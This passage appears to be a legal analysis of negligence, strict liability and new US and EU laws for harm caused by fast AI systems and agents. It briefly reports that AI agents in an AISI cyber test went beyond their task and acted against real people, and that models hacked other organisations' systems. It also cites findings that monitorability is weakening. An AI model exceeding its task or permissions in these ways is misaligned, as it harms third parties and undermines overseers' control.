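The agent also has to remain monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the advanced models AISI tested, some faster than expected. This is a serious problem for any deployer whose safety case relies on a monitor that worked on last year's model. A limit on spending or deletion depends much less on whether anyone can interpret the agent's reasoning.

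AISI had to apply these lessons to its own tests. In August 2026, it disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests before resuming most of its work. The restrictions should offer some protection even if a monitor misreads what an agent is doing, but they also make the tests less realistic.

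## Is a deployer negligent if no supervisor could have reacted in time?

When a very fast machine hurts someone, its deployer can argue that a supervisor would have made no difference. This is a good answer to a claim that somebody should have watched more closely, but a poor one to a claim that the deployer should have limited what the machine could do, run it more slowly or left it switched off. Most such lawsuits would therefore depend on what the deployer did beforehand, though a few laws make that conduct less important.

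### The impossibility defence

A negligence claim requires showing that a reasonable precaution would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose the gripper on a parcel depot's sorting machine fails, and 0.3 seconds later the machine throws a box at a worker while the supervisor is reading the news on a phone. The worker says the supervisor should have been watching.

The depot can argue that leaving the machine unwatched was not a breach, because a reasonable company does not pay for a precaution that cannot work. It can also argue that even if the supervisor was careless to read the news, this did not cause the accident, because an alert supervisor could not have prevented it.

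A careless defendant can still avoid liability if proper care would not have prevented the harm. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor declined to examine a night watchman who had been vomiting since drinking some tea. The watchman died hours later of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the doctor careless, but the widow lost her claim because the hospital could not have diagnosed the poisoning and given an antidote in time.

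Selbst (2020) states in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that no theory of negligence holds people liable if they "could not have prevented the harm through greater care", whether the theory says negligence law exists to put wrongs right or to reduce accidents. Selbst worries that AI will reduce the number of injuries but leave the people it still injures with nobody to sue, because the errors will be statistical features of the technology rather than the result of anyone's carelessness.

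Selbst thinks driving is unusually easy to supervise because the software copies something people already do, so a person can tell when it drives badly. A doctor can't check software this way when it finds patterns in scans that no human can see. This is a fair point about recognising mistakes, but a supervisor also has to react in time. On the test track, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Selbst also lists partially automated cars among the tools that expose the limits of human attention, so the claim that people can reliably oversee driving should not reassure anyone about the last two seconds before a crash.

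### A burden that approaches infinity

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin bases a similar defence on the burden of checking. If a hospital buys software because it detects tumours that doctors cannot, verifying each result would require a doctor to see more than human eyesight allows. The burden of that precaution "effectively approaches infinity". One might conclude that the usual test for negligence no longer works, or simply that the hospital was not negligent.

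The second conclusion is right about the doctor's check, where the burden of preventing harm is infinite, but it doesn't cover other precautions. The hospital might still have tested the software on its own patients, or ordered a biopsy before operating, at an ordinary cost. Similarly, a trading firm cannot read every order, but it can cap their total value.

Htin does not want to excuse deployers either, and argues that a company should count as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. Staff should practise dealing with failures, and software should show when its output is uncertain. A judge might have to write down reasons before seeing a program's risk score, so that the score doesn't anchor the decision. These duties are sensible when a machine waits for a person's response before acting, but they would do very little for the worker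 in the parcel depot, who needed a mesh screen.

Htin also warns legislators that if a law requires a person to supervise a system that no person can supervise, every company that runs it is in breach from the first day, and the employee assigned to supervise it takes the blame.

### Fault before the machine starts

Negligence law already deals with people who could not act at the critical moment but should have foreseen that this might happen. An American driver who blacks out without warning usually has a defence. In *Cohen v. Petty* (1933), the driver had never fainted before, and the injured passenger lost. The answer changes if the driver had reason to expect a blackout. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a man who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures had one while driving and killed four children. New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him with a crime for choosing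 to drive, even though he could not have steered or braked when the car hit the children.

A deployer who knows that its supervisor can't react within half a second is in a worse legal position than a driver who knows they might have a seizure. The driver will probably be fine on any given trip, but the supervisor will certainly be unable to react that fast, and the deployer can look up this limit.

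Going ahead despite a known incapacity is not in itself negligent. In *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), a Californian whose medication had controlled his epilepsy for years had a seizure and drove through the wall of a bicycle shop. He had taken his pills and seen his doctors, and the jury found that he had not been negligent. The appeal court refused to hold him liable without fault. A deployer's negligence would likewise depend on what it did about its supervisors' known inability to react in time.

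Following industry custom is not a complete defense to negligence. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day, and a captain who heard them would have sheltered in Delaware Bay, but the tugs had no working receivers. Few tug companies supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a device that is available and cheap.

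The case applies rather well to fast machines. The fault was in leaving port without a device that would have given the captains time to act. Once the storm arrived, better seamanship would not have saved the barges. A trading firm that defends itself by saying that no competitor caps its total exposure would face the same difficulty as the tug owners, provided that a working cap was available at a modest price.

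### The Hand formula, one precaution at a time

Hand later gave judges a rough method for deciding which precautions are worth taking, in a case about a missing supervisor. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

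*B < P × L*

He concluded that the attendant should have been aboard during working hours. A barge sinks slowly enough for someone to shout for help.

The formula needs care when a precaution works only some of the time. The right comparison is with the losses that precaution would prevent:

*yearly cost of the precaution < yearly chance of a loss × size of the loss × share of such losses it prevents*

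Suppose a trading firm's program has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, an expected loss of $500,000 a year. The firm could hire a watcher for $200,000 a year, who would react quickly enough to prevent 2 per cent of such losses. It could also install a hard limit for $20,000 a year, which would prevent 90 per cent.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss it prevents each year | Careless to leave out? |
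|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher | $200,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Hard limit | $20,000 | $450,000 | Yes |

The impossibility defence excuses a firm for not hiring a watcher, but not for failing to set a limit. The firm did not have to hire a watcher just because the salary was less than the $500,000 expected loss. At a salary of $200,000, a watcher would have to prevent at least 40 per cent of that loss to be worth hiring. With the limit in place, only $50,000 of expected loss remains, so by this test even a perfect watcher would not be worth the salary.

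The firm would gain little by arguing that the risk was much smaller than the claimant thinks, since the limit would still be worth its $20,000 cost even if the yearly chance of disaster were one in 2,000. The firm would do better to argue about the cost. If the limit also blocked good orders that would have earned $500,000 a year, its real cost would be $520,000, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

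The same arithmetic suggests that it is usually weaker to claim that a machine was too fast than that it had no limit. If trading slowly enough for a person to follow would cost the firm $2 million a year in profit, the formula would not require it, even if it prevented every loss. But a delay can be restricted to certain actions, such as deleting a live database, for which most companies can easily wait ten minutes.

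Real cases seldom have figures this precise. A jury may also dislike a company that estimated the cost of an injury in advance and decided to risk it. But the formula at least makes both sides discuss a particular precaution.

### The wrong nobody expected

Deployers have to guard only against risks they could reasonably foresee, which weakens the argument that the fault came earlier. If nobody could have predicted the failure, it is hard to say that anyone should have installed a limit to prevent it.

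Whether the deployer was negligent depends largely on how precisely it had to foresee the failure. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The lamp caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendants liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, even if an explosion was not. On that approach, it would not matter that Knight Capital never imagined its abandoned code would run again, because a firm that trades by computer can foresee that some fault will send too many orders.

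Selbst doubts that this will be enough for AI. If a medical program is wrong once in a thousand cases for reasons that nobody can detect, the doctor knows that errors will happen but not which patients they will affect. When most errors are unforeseeable, negligence law stops working. This seems right for programs that give advice, where the harm depends on the individual case. It is less of a problem for machines that place orders or delete files, because the deployer can limit the damage without predicting each error.

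*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (*Journal of Tort Law*) argues that developers should not benefit from this unpredictability because they chose it, often by favouring accuracy over interpretability. It recommends that courts recognise a duty of care in broad categories when AI agents injure people, so that a developer cannot get a case dismissed early by arguing that the exact path to the injury was novel. Courts would still examine foreseeability case by case when deciding breach and whether the harm was too remote. A deployer has less control over the design but often chooses between an opaque system and a simpler one.

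Some harms will still surprise everybody. The first company to suffer a new kind of failure can argue, roughly like a driver who faints at the wheel for the first time, that it had no warning. A second company can't argue this if it suffers the same failure a month after the first one was in the news.

### Proving that a limit would have worked

It is fairly easy to find out whether a deployer had set a limit, because a court can order the firm to disclose its settings, and nobody has to explain how a neural network works internally. It is harder to prove what a reasonable limit would have been. After a program loses $3 million, anyone can say that losses should have been capped at $2 million. But if a sensible firm would have capped them at $5 million, the missing cap made no difference, and the claimant loses on causation.

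The percentages in the Hand formula also matter for causation, because a claimant must usually show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the particular loss. Without better evidence, a supervisor who stops 2 per cent of losses would probably not have stopped this one, while a limit that stops 90 per cent probably would have.

A claimant can recover nothing if the missing precaution had a 45 per cent chance of preventing the harm, because that is below 50 per cent. Some American courts soften this rule in medical cases by awarding compensation for a lost chance of recovery. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that causation problems with AI closely resemble those in medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether treatment would have saved the patient, and that the law can extend its existing solutions. Courts have mostly kept the lost-chance rule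 within medicine, so a claimant cannot yet count on it in an AI case.

Another proposal would help claimants who cannot identify a specific mistake. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to adopt a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence, similar to one in product liability. If an AI model did something very like a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people were entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find that the company had been careful. The proposal covers developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind modern AI systems, but a similar rule for deployers would be most useful where the deployer holds all the logs or never kept any.

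### Machines that are safer than people

Suppose, with invented figures again, that a delivery company's human drivers injured 100 people a year, 60 of them through careless driving. The company replaces them with driverless vans, which injure 20 people a year. One of the 20 sues, arguing that the company should never have put such fast machines on the road.

That claim should fail. Taking the vans off the road would bring back the human drivers and injure 80 more people. Courts are also reluctant to call a common and useful activity negligent in itself, and tend to look for something wrong with how the defendant carried it out.

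The company's safety record should not settle every case, though. If a cheap sensor would have prevented five of the 20 injuries, leaving it out was careless towards those five people, even if the vans had prevented many other injuries. Similarly, a surgeon with excellent results is still liable for leaving a swab inside a patient.

Selbst worries about the remaining 15 people. Under the old arrangement, 60 people a year had a claim against a careless driver, and now at most five do. The streets are much safer, but most of the injured get nothing, including perhaps a few who would not have been hurt under the old arrangement. Britain and Germany largely avoid this result for self-driving vehicles by making an insurer or the vehicle's keeper pay without proof of carelessness. There is no general equivalent for software that does other jobs.

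### Paying without having been careless

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the possibility that negligence is the wrong framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot remove the risk they pose to other people. The usual alternative is strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm its activity causes no matter how careful it was. It would then be no defence that a supervisor could not have reacted in time, and the worker in the parcel depot would have to prove only that the machine threw the box.

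American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The activity must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. In support of a model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that the most powerful AI systems meet this description. It adds that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. The argument may be reasonable for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for a parcel sorter or a robotaxi, and a trading program causes no physical harm.

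Under either negligence or strict liability, the trading firm from the earlier example should buy the $20,000 limit and do without the watcher. Under negligence, other people then bear the remaining $50,000 of expected loss each year. Strict liability would shift that loss to the firm, raising its cost for the program from $20,000 to $70,000 a year.

If the program earns $60,000 a year before these costs, the firm will keep running it under negligence but switch it off under strict liability. Switching it off is better if nobody else benefits, since the program does more harm than good. But if it also saves other people $100,000 a year that the firm cannot charge for, switching it off is a mistake. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence for foundation models, since strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm even though they are not paid for many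 of the benefits to the public.

Neither rule has much effect on a company with too little money to pay damages. A firm with $1 million in assets and no insurance cannot pay a $50 million judgment, so it has little financial reason to spend $20,000 a year to avoid one.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee, so the impossibility defence also protects the employer if the employee could not have reacted in time. Courts could extend the rule to treat the program like an employee, but they would then have to decide what counts as a mistake by a program. A human driver who fails to brake within half a second has done nothing wrong, but it is unclear whether a judge should apply the same standard to a machine that could have braked in a twentieth of that time.

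A simpler route is to treat the machine's output as the company's own. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, calling them "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". Google had argued that users could check the summaries themselves. Speed was not at issue, since users had as much time as they wanted, but the ruling is awkward for any deployer who hopes to shift supervision to the public with a warning label.

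### Whom the new rules bind

Of these laws, California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to addressing the impossibility defence. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, including deployers. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still raise arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A deployer can therefore probably still argue that no supervisor could have stopped the system in time, because that is an argument about causation. Judges will have to separate this argument from the barred one, and some defendants will no doubt try to present one as the other.

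EU countries must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market or into service after that date, and it counts software as a product. The directive mainly binds manufacturers and importers. It also applies to a deployer that built the system or substantially modified it, so it would cover a robotaxi company with its own software but not a courier firm that bought its vans.

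The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Htin explains that a court must presume the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The victim must still show that the link is likely. The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury and damage to private property or data. It would not cover an investor who lost money to a runaway algorithm, or the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS.

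The AI Agent Accountability Act, one of two US proposals from October 2026 on AI agents, would make both operators (roughly, deployers) and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

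Developers and operators would face different tests. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This test is close to ordinary negligence. For an operator, the report mentions actual knowledge and recklessness, which are much harder to prove. A company that deployed an agent without thinking about the danger might therefore not be liable under the new Act and face only the negligence claim that already exists.

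Representative Lori Trahan's proposal is stricter but binds fewer parties. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, she calls it a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The impossibility defence would therefore not help a developer, but the rule apparently would not cover a deployer who had merely bought the agent.

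An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, also placed most of the responsibility on developers. According to the National Law Review, deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation, but could ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and able to pay.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What the victim still has to show | Does "nobody could have reacted" help? |
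|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who owes a duty of care, including deployers | A missing precaution that would probably have worked | Yes, if the missing precaution was a watcher |
| Vicarious liability | Employers | A wrong by an employee at work | Yes, if the wrong was a slow reaction |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity | That the activity caused the harm | No |
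| California's AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users of AI | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Probably, as an argument about causation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, importers and some others who supply or modify products | A defect, damage and a link, with some presumptions | Not if the product was defective |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers of AI agents, for hacking | Recklessness by an operator, or missing safeguards by a developer | Rarely, since the fault comes before the attack |
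| Trahan's draft | Developers of AI agents | Harm by the agent of a kind the Act covers | No |

Most of these rules burden developers more than deployers, which is odd when the deployer chose the speed, permissions and limits. A developer who is strictly liable for an agent might pass some of the pressure on to deployers by charging more or by refusing customers who won't accept a spending cap. But the developer would have little influence over a customer running a modified copy on its own computers.

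### Repairing negligence or replacing it

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main source of liability for developing and releasing foundation models. Negligence covers any careless conduct, whereas a product liability claim needs a product and so fits badly when a company uses a model internally or lets someone steal it. Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care so that victims could recover for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. If courts applied the same idea to deployers, a company whose agent defrauded strangers could no longer rely on the rule against claims for purely financial loss. The wider duty would presumably not cover an honest pricing error.

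The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the gap is wider than that. Stanciuc reports his warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

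Weil's warning doesn't apply to every case. A deployer who gave an agent unrestricted access to a bank account and ignored the obvious danger can be negligent under current law, at least if someone suffers a kind of harm that courts compensate. Negligence law leaves a gap when the developer and the deployer both took reasonable care, or when the agent caused only financial loss to a stranger. Criminal law leaves a separate gap because the main American hacking statute requires intent, and prosecutors have no one's intent to prove when a program acted on its own.

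Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, takes a position between the two. According to Roll Call, Ohm told senators that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, but he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The Trump administration has been promoting existing liability law as an alternative to new safety rules. But Eastland found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful companies have to be (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). A deployer deciding this year whether to spend $20,000 on a limit has to guess how a court will later judge that decision.

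Liability can also discourage companies from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, even though society depends heavily on them to find those risks. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation before release, with government or independent experts checking the work. Deployers face a smaller version of the problem. A careful company should measure how often its supervisors react too late, but those measurements would also be a claimant's best evidence against it.
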